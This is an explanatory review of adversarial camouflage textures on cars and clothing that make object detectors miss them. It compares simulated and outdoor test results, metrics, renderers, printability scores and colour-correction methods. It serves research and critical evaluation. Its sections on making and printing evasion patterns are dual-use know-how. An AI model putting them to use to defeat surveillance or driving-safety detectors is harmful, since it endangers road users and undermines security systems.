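# Outdoor tests of adversarial camouflage on clothing and vehicles, and how they compare with simulation

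## What is an adversarial camouflage texture, and what does an outdoor test of one involve?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that draws labelled boxes around the things in an image, such as cars or pedestrians, and gives each box a confidence score. Surveillance and driving systems rely on such models. An adversarial camouflage texture is a pattern, covering most of a garment or a vehicle's bodywork, that is computed to make a detector miss or mislabel the wearer or vehicle. Unlike military camouflage, it need not hide anything from human eyes, and some published textures are bright mosaics that passers-by would notice.

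The texture differs from an adversarial patch, which is a small printed area stuck to a flat part of an object or held in front of a person. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *ACTIVE* that a patch can fail from some viewing angles. A patch on a bonnet, for example, does nothing against a camera behind the car. *CAMOU*, an early attempt on vehicles, instead used a simulator to learn a camouflage for them. In *FCA*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) later introduced "full coverage", which covers the vehicle's surface except for the glass, tyres and lights. When Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a wrapped full-size car outdoors in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, the bare windows, wheels and headlights sometimes let detectors label it as another kind of vehicle.

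### How a detector's output becomes a score

For each candidate box, a detector such as YOLOv3 (a frequent target in this field) gives a position and size, an objectness score for whether the box contains anything, and a probability for each class of object. Suryanto and colleagues multiply the objectness score by the class score to get a single detection score. The tester sets a confidence threshold, and the software ignores every box that scores below it. A box in exactly the right place still counts as a miss if its score is too low, as the survey *Beyond Few-shot Object Detection* (2024) explains. A texture therefore only has to push the score under the threshold, even if the detector still produces the box.

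The choice of confidence threshold can decide the result. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for camouflage projected onto model cars 180 mm long, but in one condition the only limit it reports on the detector's confidence is that it stayed below 0.55. Di and colleagues set their threshold at 0.25, so a car that scored 0.5 would count as detected in their test.

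A box must also be in the right place. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this by dividing the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a car is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Under the usual cut-off of 0.5, the box counts as correct. If it were 100 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would be 0.33 and the box would count as wrong.

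In a hypothetical example, the detector draws ten boxes across ten photographs, each showing one car. When the boxes are ranked by confidence, the first seven and the tenth are correct, while the eighth and ninth are on a hedge and a rubbish skip. Two cars get no box. The top six boxes score above 0.5, and all ten score above 0.25.

- With the threshold at 0.5, six boxes remain and all are correct. Precision (the share of boxes that are correct) is 100%, recall (the share of cars found) is 60%, and the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall, is 40%.
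- With the threshold at 0.25, all ten boxes remain and eight are correct. Precision is 80%, recall is 80% and the miss rate is 20%.

The photographs and the detector are the same in both cases, and the miss rate has halved.

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, computed over the whole ranking, so it doesn't depend on a single confidence threshold. In the example, precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.7 and is 0.8 at the last correct box, so AP is 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.78. AP@0.5, also written AP50, means AP with an IoU cut-off of 0.5. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a simulation benchmark for physical attacks, calls the 0.5 a confidence threshold, but the standard reading is an IoU threshold, as in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025). The curve can also be interpolated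 in two ways, which give different values (Padilla, Netto and da Silva, *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*).

AP can understate a texture's effect because it depends only on how the boxes rank by confidence. If a texture cut the confidence on every car from 0.9 to 0.3, and no false box scored above 0.3, AP would not change, but the miss rate at a threshold of 0.5 would rise from zero to 100%. A milder version of this probably happened in the full-size test by Di and colleagues. With the detector YOLOv5, AP50 fell only from 98.80% to 94.06%, but the miss rate rose from 3.87% to 17.00%. An AP of 94% requires the detector to find roughly 94% of the cars at some level of confidence, while a miss rate of 17% means it found 83%, so the AP figure almost certainly includes low-scoring boxes that the miss rate leaves out.

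Many papers instead report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of images in which the attack succeeds, but they define the rate differently.

### How a texture is made

Researchers cannot print and photograph every draft of a texture, so they render it. The usual tool is CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. Users can set the weather, the sun and the cameras, and they don't have to label the vehicles because CARLA supplies their exact bounding boxes. A program lays the texture over a 3D model, often using a UV map, which assigns each point on the surface a place in a flat 2D image. It then runs the detector on the rendered picture and adjusts the texture to lower the detector's score. A pattern tuned to a single view tends to fail once the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues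 (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this with expectation over transformation, which optimises the average result over a chosen distribution $T$ of viewpoints, distances, lighting conditions and camera noise. For a detector with score $s$, this means looking for the texture $x$ that makes $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[s(t(x))]$ small, where each $t$ is a random combination of these conditions.

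Athalye and colleagues worked with image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. The classifier labeled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82% of 100 photographs, and their baseball an espresso in 59%. The researchers acknowledged that a weakness of the method is that nobody can write down the true distribution of physical conditions. $T$ only approximates it, so the texture's robustness depends on how good that approximation is.

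The detector that supplies the score during this process is called the white-box detector, and any other detector is a black-box detector. Wang and colleagues, for example, computed their texture using scores from YOLOv3 and then tested it on four other detectors.

### From file to score

Lian and colleagues write the physical part of the process as two transformations. $T_{D2P}$ carries the texture from the digital file to the physical object, and $T_{P2D}$ carries the object back into a digital image. If $\delta$ is the texture as a file, $x$ the scene without it and $f$ the detector, the output in a physical test is

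$$f(x + T_{P2D}(T_{D2P}(\delta)))$$

whereas a purely digital attack gives $f(x + \delta)$. A simulator replaces both transformations with a renderer's approximation of them.

The test by Di and colleagues shows how many steps $T_{D2P}$ can involve. Their texture was made for a different car from the Peugeot 307 they had available, so they matched bonnet to bonnet and door to door on the two UV maps, rescaled each region separately and blended the seams. The pattern was also sized for a 1:24 model, so they enlarged it with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail missing from the original file. Before printing, they measured how far the colours lay outside the printer's range. They used matte PVC film because glossy film produces highlights in sunlight. All of these steps come before any photographs are taken, and each can alter the pattern. Di and colleagues report that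 the stretching, cropping and seam work degraded it.

Mounting changes the texture's shape as well. A flat sheet must bend to fit a curved door, and clothing folds differently with every step the wearer takes. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, printed a UV map and stuck it to a full-size Audi. They name lighting and deformation of the UV map as causes of the gap between simulated and physical results, but leave measuring the contribution of each to future work.

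In $T_{P2D}$, sun and cloud first change the colours that reach the lens, and shadows fall across the pattern. The camera's exposure and noise then affect the image, and its distance from the object determines how many pixels the pattern covers. Testers try to sample these conditions. Di and colleagues parked the car facing north, south, east and west in turn, photographed it while walking around it at two distances, and took more pictures from a rooftop about two storeys up. They took 394 images in all, including those of the car without the film. Lyu and colleagues built a platform with six cameras, arranged as in the driving dataset nuScenes, and collected 150 samples for each condition of the car.

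The car without the film is the clean control. An outdoor test needs one because detectors also miss ordinary cars. In simulation, the program can render the same scene again with ordinary paint, but outdoors the two sets of photographs never match exactly. Lian and colleagues show examples of physical comparisons in which the viewing angles and shadows differ. In the Peugeot test, about a week passed between the two sets because the film had to be produced and fitted. Two of the detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, then missed the camouflaged car slightly less often than the clean one (12.70% against 14.10%, and 10.40% against 13.60%), and the Peugeot paper attributes this partly to the interval. If that is right, a difference of three percentage points in this test could come from the weather or the photographer's position.

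Physical tests also tend to leave out a random-noise control. Lian and colleagues include objects covered in random noise in their simulated benchmark, to separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of any odd-looking surface. Di and colleagues compared the camouflaged car only with the clean one. Lyu and colleagues also tested a rival adversarial texture, but not a random one. A detector trained on ordinary cars might do a little worse on any car with a conspicuous wrap, and neither test measures how much of the effect comes from this.

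The last steps are software. The tester picks the detector, its trained weights, the confidence threshold and the measure.

### Comparisons that are easy to confuse

When an outdoor result is lower than a simulated one, the object or the detector has often changed along with the setting, so outdoor conditions may not explain the whole difference.

A comparison of simulation with a physical test should keep the object, the detector and the measure fixed. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports physical success rates between 65.71% and 72.76% for three groups of detectors, using a 1:18 model car. It attributes the decline from simulation mainly to differences between the CARLA scenes and those of the physical test. Lyu and colleagues used a real car but changed the measure. In simulation, their texture lowered average precision (AP) from 0.618 to 0.191 for the white-box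 model, BEVFormer-base, which merges several camera views into one map of the surroundings. On the street, they report an attack success rate (ASR) of 49.60% for the same model. Both results show an effect, but the sim-to-real gap can't be calculated by subtracting one measure from the other.

A physical test can use a scale model or a full-size object. *R-PGA* (2026) describes a thorough scale-model test, with a 1:24 model car, three levels of light and about 1,200 images for each texture, taken from 20 to 50 cm away. Those distances correspond to 4.8 to 12 metres at full size, but the grain of the print and the camera's depth of focus do not scale up in the same way. Miss rates can also differ widely between settings without any camouflage. In the clean controls of Di and colleagues, YOLOv5 missed 28.78% of the cars in simulation, 31.56% of the model cars and 3.87% of the real ones. Miss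 rates for camouflaged cars therefore mean little unless each is compared with the baseline for its own setting.

Researchers can measure how well a texture carries over from the targeted detector to others, either in simulation or outdoors. In the street test by Lyu and colleagues, the black-box models did no better than the white-box one. The ASR was 46.99%, 64.41% and 42.13% for the three black-box models, an average of 51.18%. The Peugeot test doesn't allow this comparison, because its texture was computed against YOLOv3, which Di and colleagues did not run on the photographs. Every outdoor figure in that study is therefore a black-box figure, for a car that the texture was not designed for. The simulated figures come from some of the same black-box detectors, so the choice of detector cannot by itself explain why the effect shrank between the simulator and the street, though the change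 of car might explain part of it.

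## What does a success rate measured in simulation tell us?

A texture can lose most of its effect before anyone prints it, because researchers often compute it in one program and test it in another. Improving a texture step by step requires calculating how a small change in each colour would change the detector's score. Game engines such as Unreal Engine 4 (UE4), on which CARLA runs, don't provide that calculation, so many researchers use a simpler "differentiable" renderer, whose pictures leave out some of what the game engine draws. Papers report scores from both kinds of program as simulated results.

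FCA, the full-coverage texture, came from a renderer of the simpler kind. Wang and colleagues cut the car out of each CARLA image and pasted their own rendering of the camouflaged car in its place. If $m$ is a mask that equals 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere, $O$ the rendered car and $I$ the CARLA image, the detector's input is

$$I_{adv} = m \cdot O + (1 - m) \cdot I$$

The light in the CARLA street does not affect $O$, so the pasted car shows no reflections or shadows from the street. The test of distances and viewing angles left out the street too, and showed the detector a car on a plain background.

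An evaluation run for DARPA, the US defence research agency, used the same shortcut, scoring only patches composited digitally onto the image, according to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). The paper instead renders its patches inside CARLA, where the weather and nearby objects change how the patches look.

### One texture, two renderers

Suryanto and colleagues measured how much effectiveness a texture loses between the two kinds of program. They scored four textures computed against YOLOv3, each in the renderer that had produced it, and then scored them again in UE4 on the same car model, an Audi e-tron. With its normal paint, the car had an AP@0.5 of 99.57% in UE4.

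| Texture | AP@0.5 in its own renderer (%) | AP@0.5 in UE4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88.55 | 96.09 |
| FCA | 52.05 | 92.28 |
| DTA | 16.91 | 41.95 |
| ACTIVE | 1.28 | 7.29 |

Compared with the clean car, FCA lowered the detector's AP by about 48 points in its own renderer but by only about 7 in Unreal Engine 4, even though both tests were simulated.

The ACTIVE paper gives two causes. Light reflecting off the metallic bodywork in UE4 mostly hid the FCA and DAS textures, which had been computed with a renderer that could not draw such reflections. DTA, an earlier method from the same group as ACTIVE, did account for lighting, but it projected its repeating pattern onto the car too crudely, so on curved panels the pattern it optimised differed slightly from the one UE4 drew.

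Suryanto and colleagues were comparing their own method, ACTIVE, with its rivals, and some of their choices favoured it. They took the FCA and DAS textures from the official code but rebuilt DTA in their own environment. They also trained ACTIVE's renderer, a neural network, on 50,625 images from CARLA, so it had learned to imitate the program used for the final test. ACTIVE's small loss in UE4 is therefore weak evidence about a real car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of how researchers test driving systems, notes more generally that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with physical outcomes.

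The UE4 tests may also have underestimated FCA. The reflections come from a metallic surface, and matte film like that on the Peugeot avoids much of the glare outdoors. Still, *R-PGA*, by a second competing team, found FCA similarly weak against YOLOv3 in CARLA, where it lowered AP only from 52.51% to 49.82%. FCA did better against Faster R-CNN, lowering AP from 57.12% to 35.11%, so the failure depends partly on the detector.

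Scores also change within a single simulator. When Suryanto and colleagues repeated the UE4 test with a wider range of camera positions, YOLOv3's AP on the clean car dropped from 99.57% to 90.67%. FCA became more effective, with AP falling from 92.28% to 76.92%, while ACTIVE became less effective, with AP rising from 7.29% to 19.52%. The test also included two control patterns. A random texture lowered AP to 70.01%, and what the paper calls a naive camouflage pattern lowered it to 60.26%, so both were more effective than FCA and DAS. ACTIVE was still far more effective than either control, but the random texture alone lowered AP by roughly 20 points, compared with ACTIVE's 71.

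Suryanto and colleagues set a confidence threshold of 0.30 for their detectors, which makes these AP figures harder to interpret. If they applied it before computing AP, the precision-recall curve leaves out boxes below 0.30, and the resulting AP behaves more like a miss rate than standard AP does.

### What the detector learned from

Most of the detectors in these tests were trained on photographs, usually from COCO, a large public collection of labelled images, so they may miss a rendered car simply because it looks unfamiliar. In the simulation by Di and colleagues, YOLOv5 missed more than a quarter of the clean cars. If "success" means a missed car, a texture with no effect would have had that same success rate. A low baseline has the opposite effect when the measure is the drop in AP. It makes a texture look less effective, because an AP that starts at 50% can fall by at most 50 points.

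It is less clear how often rendering itself causes such misses. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* and its supplement, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) compared detectors trained on real images with detectors trained on synthetic ones. They trained one copy each of RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 on aerial photographs of a district in New Zealand, and another copy of each on synthetic aerial images made with PyTorch3D, a differentiable renderer. They then tested all six detectors on unmodified cars.

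The detectors trained on photographs also worked well on rendered images. Their AP was 80–96% on photographs, 93–96% on PyTorch3D images and 82–96% on images from Blender, a more realistic renderer. Faster R-CNN scored higher on the PyTorch3D images (93.31%) than on photographs (80.34%). The detectors trained on renders scored above 99% on PyTorch3D images but only 49–64% on photographs.

A result from aerial images may not hold at street level. At 12.5 cm per pixel, a car is only about 36 pixels long, and the team had tuned the blur in its renders to resemble the photographs. Street-level images show far more paintwork and reflected light, which are hard to render accurately. Even so, a low clean score at street level may not be caused by the renderer. YOLOv3's clean AP in CARLA was 99.57% and 90.67% in the two ACTIVE tests and 52.51% in *R-PGA*. The *R-PGA* images include darkness, fog,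 distances of up to 20 metres and views from directly overhead, whereas the wider ACTIVE test stopped at 15 metres and 45 degrees above the horizontal. The choice of views probably explains much of the difference, because few photographs in COCO show a car from straight above.

The overhead study also found a distortion that a clean control would not reveal. Its measure is the effective attack success rate (EASR):

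$$\text{EASR} = \frac{\text{vehicles lost} - \text{vehicles gained}}{\text{vehicles found with their original surface}}$$

A vehicle is "lost" if the detector finds it with its original surface but misses it with the new texture, and "gained" if the reverse happens. The table gives the EASR of three textures. The figures for render-trained detectors are averages over the three models, and those for photo-trained detectors are the lowest and highest of the three.

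| Texture | Render-trained, PyTorch3D images | Render-trained, Blender images | Photo-trained, Blender images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, no restrictions | 95.77% | 70.02% | 98.72–99.60% |
| Optimised, blocks in five colours, windows left clear | 12.70% | 44.64% | 91.11–97.98% |
| Random blocks in five colours | 3.16% | 20.24% | 77.88–84.27% |

The optimised texture in the middle row scores anywhere from 12.70% to 97.98%, depending on the renderer and on what the detector had learned from. Changing the renderer lowered one optimised score and raised the other, so a more realistic renderer doesn't always produce a weaker attack. (The backgrounds changed along with the renderer, which could account for part of this.)

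The random-texture result is the most useful one for interpreting other papers. The texture wasn't optimised against any detector, yet it hid about four in five of the cars that the photo-trained detectors had found in clean renders, where they had seemed to perform well. An odd surface combined with rendering was apparently enough to defeat them. A paper that reported only the clean car and its own texture would have credited the whole effect to the optimisation. The random blocks covered the windows, which the texture in the middle row left clear, so the comparison between those two rows isn't exact. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues ran no physical test, so it remains unknown whether random blocks on a real car's roof would also hide it from the detectors.

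Some researchers correct the baseline by first training the detector on simulated images. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 on CARLA data before attacking them, and *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* used a COCO detector fine-tuned on CARLA images. This seems to keep the detector from missing a car just because it looks unusual. In the 2025 benchmark, covering the car in random noise had little effect on the detectors, which fits the 3.16% in the table above.

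The drawback of using a detector trained only on CARLA images as the target is that no one would use that detector on a street. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) tested versions of one detector, YOLO26m, on 500 real roadside images. The mean IoU between matched boxes and the true ones was 0.799 for the version trained on COCO and 0.538 for the version trained on CARLA. COCO is much larger than the 4,748 CARLA images used, so rendering may not explain the whole difference. Adding 500 real images to the CARLA training set raised the mean IoU to 0.888. A texture's success against a CARLA-only detector would be hard to generalize to the detectors that outdoor testers run on their photographs.

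### Better light, and whether it helps

*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), which introduced DAS, described CARLA as simulating a world "nearly the same as the real world". Later work suggests that simulations could be more realistic. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* proposes replicating the physical test site more accurately in future. Other teams have tried to improve the simulated lighting. According to *R-PGA*, RAUCA (2024) added a network that simulates different weather and lighting during optimisation, and GRAC (2025) models how light interacts with the surface.

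*R-PGA* starts from photographs of the object. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs an object as a cloud of small coloured ellipsoids that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. In the standard version, each ellipsoid's colour varies with the viewing direction and combines the effects of paint and light. With the same team's earlier method, PGA, the optimiser could therefore give the car different patterns from different viewpoints. No printer can produce such a texture, so part of PGA's simulated score came from a pattern that couldn't be made. *R-PGA* stores the surface's own colour separately from its roughness, its metallic quality and the light falling on it. The optimiser then has to produce a single pattern, which the program can show under different lighting. *R-PGA* also uses more of its optimisation steps on the views and lighting conditions in which the attack keeps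 failing.

The reconstruction still has limits. The background comes from an image-translation network trained on CARLA scenes. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test driving systems, reports that practitioners still have difficulty with materials, reflections and deformation in Gaussian splatting.

*R-PGA* tested six textures in CARLA and on a 1:24 model car, with YOLOv3 as the detector in both. The table gives the detector's AP@0.5 in per cent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The average for the model car also includes results under strong light.

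| Texture | CARLA | Model car, average | Model car, normal light | Model car, low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean car) | 52.51 | 91.31 | 91.34 | 91.69 |
| R-PGA | 2.27 | 28.40 | 18.49 | 36.37 |
| ACTIVE | 19.34 | 32.83 | 24.25 | 39.58 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11.21 | 34.52 | 22.12 | 45.34 |
| GCAC | 12.07 | 56.17 | 23.45 | 81.51 |
| GRAC | 15.15 | 62.70 | 45.02 | 81.63 |
| DTA | 34.62 | 83.27 | 80.35 | 90.74 |

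R-PGA's texture was the strongest on the model car at every light level, but the physical gain was modest. The paper reports a gain of 6.12 points over RAUCA-E2E, a successor to RAUCA. The lead over ACTIVE, the second-best texture in the paper's results, was 4.43 points.

Whether the texture was weaker on the model car than in CARLA depends on how the drop in AP is measured. The texture removed more points on the model car (63, compared with 50 in CARLA) but a smaller share of the clean score (69%, compared with 96%). Both comparisons are imperfect because the model car was photographed from only two camera elevations, 30 and 60 degrees, while the CARLA images covered the full range from ground level to directly overhead.

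The ranking of the competing methods also changed. ACTIVE was fifth of the six in CARLA but second on the model car, ahead of three newer methods that had outperformed it in simulation. Another table in the paper assigns several of the simulated scores to different methods, with ACTIVE and DTA swapped, so at least one of the two tables contains an error. If the other table is right, ACTIVE was last in CARLA and rose even further.

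Better modelling of light doesn't clearly account for the physical gain. GRAC was designed with light in mind, yet in low light it lowered the clean car's AP by only about 10 points. The AP for R-PGA nearly doubled between normal and low light, rising by 17.88 points. The AP for ACTIVE changed by 15.33 points over the same range, even though its optimisation handled light only by training on a fixed renderer's output with random brightness and contrast.

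*R-PGA* does not test the effect of relighting outside simulation. In simulation, switching off relighting raised the average AP across six detectors from 6.77% to 12.61%. PGA, which has the photographic reconstruction without the relighting, appears in the CARLA results but not in the model-car results. On YOLOv3 in CARLA, the two methods were less than one point apart, at 3.18% for PGA and 2.27% for R-PGA.

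## How much of the texture is lost in printing it on fabric or film?

A simulator can light a texture accurately and still show it in colours that no printer can make. Screens emit red, green and blue light, while ink absorbs part of the light that falls on it. A print therefore can't be brighter than the blank sheet beneath it, and its strongest colours are usually duller than a screen's. Vivid blues, greens and magentas often lie inside a screen's gamut (the range of colours it can produce) but outside a printer's, and an optimiser that works only with RGB values will use them if they lower the detector's score.

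A printing system has to replace colours it cannot print with ones it can. *On the Rendition of Unprintable Colors* (1987) describes the aim of this replacement as a pleasing result, which suits a magazine. But a detector may depend on colour differences whose loss a human viewer would not notice, and the process does nothing to preserve them.

The gamut also varies with the press and the paper. *Methods to Calculate the Number of Reproducible Spot Colours* (Filicetti, 2016) tested how many standard Pantone colours four printing processes can reproduce. The count depends on how much colour error the tester allows. Print shops store a device's gamut in a file called an ICC profile, and El Asaleh, Filicetti and Sharma note that software can use the profile to warn a designer about colours outside the gamut.

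On cloth, dye can spread along the threads and blur the border between two colours, the weave casts tiny shadows, and stretching can expose undyed fibre. A glossy surface reflects some light like a mirror, which adds the colour of the sky to the colour of the ink. The camera also adjusts white balance, contrast and sharpness automatically, so two photographs of the same print can contain different RGB values.

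### The non-printability score

Many attacks try to keep the texture within the printer's gamut by adding a penalty, the non-printability score (NPS), to the quantity that the optimiser minimises. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used it for patches that hide people from detectors. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes the score as the distance between the pattern and a library of printable colours. In its common form, it is

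$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{p} \min_{c \in C} \lVert p - c \rVert$$

where $p$ runs over the pixels of the texture and $C$ is the set of printable colours.

Suppose a pixel has the RGB value (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), on a scale from 0 to 1, and the printer can make only (0.8, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.7). The distance to the first colour is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.245$, and the distance to the second is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.412$. The pixel adds the smaller distance, 0.245, to the score. If it matched either colour exactly, it would add nothing.

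Sharif and colleagues introduced the score in 2016 for printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. Their formula multiplies a pixel's distances to all the printable colours instead of taking the smallest, then sums the products over the pixels. The pixel in the example would add 0.245 × 0.412 = 0.101. Both forms give zero for an exact match, but the product also depends on printable colours that are irrelevant to the pixel. If the printer could make a third colour, at a distance of 0.5 from the pixel's colour, the product would halve to about 0.05, while the common form would still give 0.245 because the nearest printable colour would be no closer.

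To find out which colours were printable, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the RGB range and photographed it. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, they assumed that the printer could make every colour the camera recorded. The resulting set of colours is specific to one printer, paper, camera and light. The non-printability score based on it doesn't account for how the colours change in different light, how the surface reflects at other angles, or how another camera would record it. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes an eyeglass attack that needed a separate model of how its colours change with the brightness of the light. Standard colour-measuring instruments also work under fixed conditions, lighting a print at 45 degrees and reading it from directly above. *Quantification of Faithful “Color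 Appearance” Reproduction, and Application to New Products* (2016) reports that their readings often disagree with viewers' judgements, depending on the surroundings.

A low score also doesn't mean the printer will reproduce the file's colours accurately. The score checks whether a colour is in the printable set, but the printer may turn that RGB value into a different colour from the set.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, rejected the score for more practical reasons. They found it hard to decide how much weight to give it against the attack itself. The score's slope can also jump when a different printable colour becomes the nearest one, which makes the optimisation harder.

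### Predicting the printed colour

Xu and colleagues instead printed a chart of 960 colours on a T-shirt and photographed it with an iPhone X. They then fitted a quadratic formula that predicts the photographed colour from the colour in the file. During optimisation, the program applies this formula to each draft of the pattern, so the detector is scored on the colours the camera is expected to record.

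Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, used the same approach with 729 colours, made from nine levels each of red, green and blue. If $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are the colour values in the file, the predicted value of channel $i$ in the photograph is

$$y_i = \sum_{a_1+a_2+a_3 \le 6} w^{i}_{a_1,a_2,a_3}\, x_1^{a_1} x_2^{a_2} x_3^{a_3}$$

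where the weights $w$ come from the fit. This gives 84 weights per channel, compared with 10 for a quadratic. So many weights could simply memorise the chart, so the team fitted the formula to a random half of the colours and tested it on the other half. They averaged the results over 20 such splits, and the error on the unseen colours was smallest at around the sixth degree.

A chart captures the combined effect of dye, weave and camera, which the NPS can't do, but only for one set of conditions. Xu and colleagues filmed their tests with an iPhone X as well, so their formula may work better for that phone than for a security camera. Neither paper compares garments made with and without the colour correction, so they don't show how much of the attack's effectiveness the correction preserves.

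### A direct comparison of digital and printed patches

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, compared the same patches on screen and in print. They computed patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, using one attack against YOLOv3 and another against Faster R-CNN. They pasted each patch into a photograph of the object. Then they printed it as a sticker on an industrial printer costing about $35,000, stuck it on the object and photographed the result from half a metre away. The table gives the detectors' average confidence in the five objects.

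| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Average of both | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The digital patches lowered average confidence by 0.31 and the printed ones by 0.07, so the printed patches had less than a quarter of the digital effect. Most of their effect on YOLOv3 came from the cup, where confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.58. Average confidence for the other four objects was about 0.95 with or without the printed patch. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the digital patches would have hidden an object in two of the ten cases and the printed patches in none.

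These patches covered only part of an object, and the loss may differ for a texture that covers a whole car or garment. Biton and colleagues generated them with a software library's default settings, apparently without a non-printability score (NPS) or a colour chart, so a pattern designed for printing should lose less.

To explain the loss, the team compared three digital patches with their printed versions, using three cameras. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed. This count is a poor measure of how much texture was lost, because it treats a barely measurable change in shade the same as a change from black to white. Even when the team photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds, 78.26% of the pixels differed from one photograph to the next.

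The paper also reports that the largest difference in any colour value averaged 221 out of a possible 255 between the digital and printed patches, compared with 75 between repeated photographs, so camera noise alone probably doesn't explain the change. But a maximum can come from a single pixel, and a sharp edge in the pattern could produce a very large difference if the two images were slightly misaligned. The paper attributes the differences to printing, but it compared colours in a digital file with colours in a photograph, which the room's light and the lens can also affect.

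Biton and colleagues avoided printing by projecting each draft of the patch onto the object. They photographed the result and used the photograph to improve the next draft, so the optimisation took any colour error into account. Projection worked better than stickers under some conditions, such as on light-coloured surfaces. This comparison doesn't measure how much of the original loss came from ink, because the projected patches also altered the image more strongly than the printed ones.

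### Loss of fine detail

Printing and photographing a pattern can blur it as well as change its colours. Xu and colleagues varied a smoothness penalty, which discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. With a weak penalty, the pattern succeeded in 82% of digital tests but only 51% of physical ones. The stronger penalty they chose for the final T-shirt lowered digital success to 74% but raised physical success to 57%. They suggest that the camera could not capture the sharper pattern well, but dye spreading in the cloth would have a similar effect, and the test can't separate the two.

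A smoother texture can also help when nothing is printed. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, removing the smoothness penalty lowered the success rate against the white-box detectors in CARLA from 76.81% to 63.67%. Some of the simulated cameras were 40 metres away, where fine detail occupies less than a pixel, which may be why the result differs from the T-shirt's digital test.

### Cloth, paper and film

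The material the texture is printed on, often called the carrier, affects the texture's colour and shape. The studies differ in how they dealt with colour and whether they checked the result.

| Study | Carrier | How it dealt with colour | Colour error reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | White T-shirt | Chart of 960 colours | No figure, only a picture of the predicted chart |
| Hu and colleagues (2023) | Printed cloth panels, sewn together | Chart of 729 colours | Plotted for colours left out of the fit |
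| Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* | Polyester cloth, cut and sewn by a tailor | Random changes of brightness and contrast during optimisation | None in the main paper |
| Biton and colleagues | Heavy paper stickers | No colour correction described for the stickers | Pixel differences between digital and printed patches |
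| *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* | Aluminised matte PET film on a 1:18 model car | Renderer that models reflected light | None in the account of the physical test |

The 2022 clothing study and the film study in effect assumed that the colour error was too small to matter. This may have been reasonable for the film. Success rates on the model car were 9 to 11 percentage points lower than in CARLA, and that difference includes the effects of printing, mounting, light and the camera. Printing could have lowered the success rate by more than 11 points only if something else in the physical test had made the attack easier.

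Paper is a cheap material for printing a model car's texture, but it hardly stretches, so it creases on curved bodywork unless someone cuts it. Its gloss depends on the type of paper. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) reports that Sharif and colleagues printed their eyeglass frames on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer. Matte film, like that on the Peugeot, avoids most of the glare of glossy paper and can stretch to fit a car's panels, but this also stretches the pattern.

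### Fitting a flat print to a curved surface

A flat sheet can bend around a cylinder without stretching, but not around a surface that curves in two directions, such as a bumper. A UV map of a car must therefore distort some areas, and the printed sheet has to stretch, crease or be cut to undo the distortion. A simulator undoes it exactly, but a person fitting film by hand can only approximate this, even when the texture was designed for that car.

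Clothing has an advantage because tailors already make it from flat pieces. Hu, Chu and colleagues used the sewing pattern as their texture map, printed each piece on fabric and had the pieces sewn together. Simulating how the garment would stretch was difficult because two points on either side of a seam can be far apart on the flat map, so a simple distortion of the map moved colours from the back of the shirt onto the sleeves. The team solved this by making a second map on which the pieces join at the seams. The program distorts the pattern on the joined map, then looks up the right colour on the sewing pattern.

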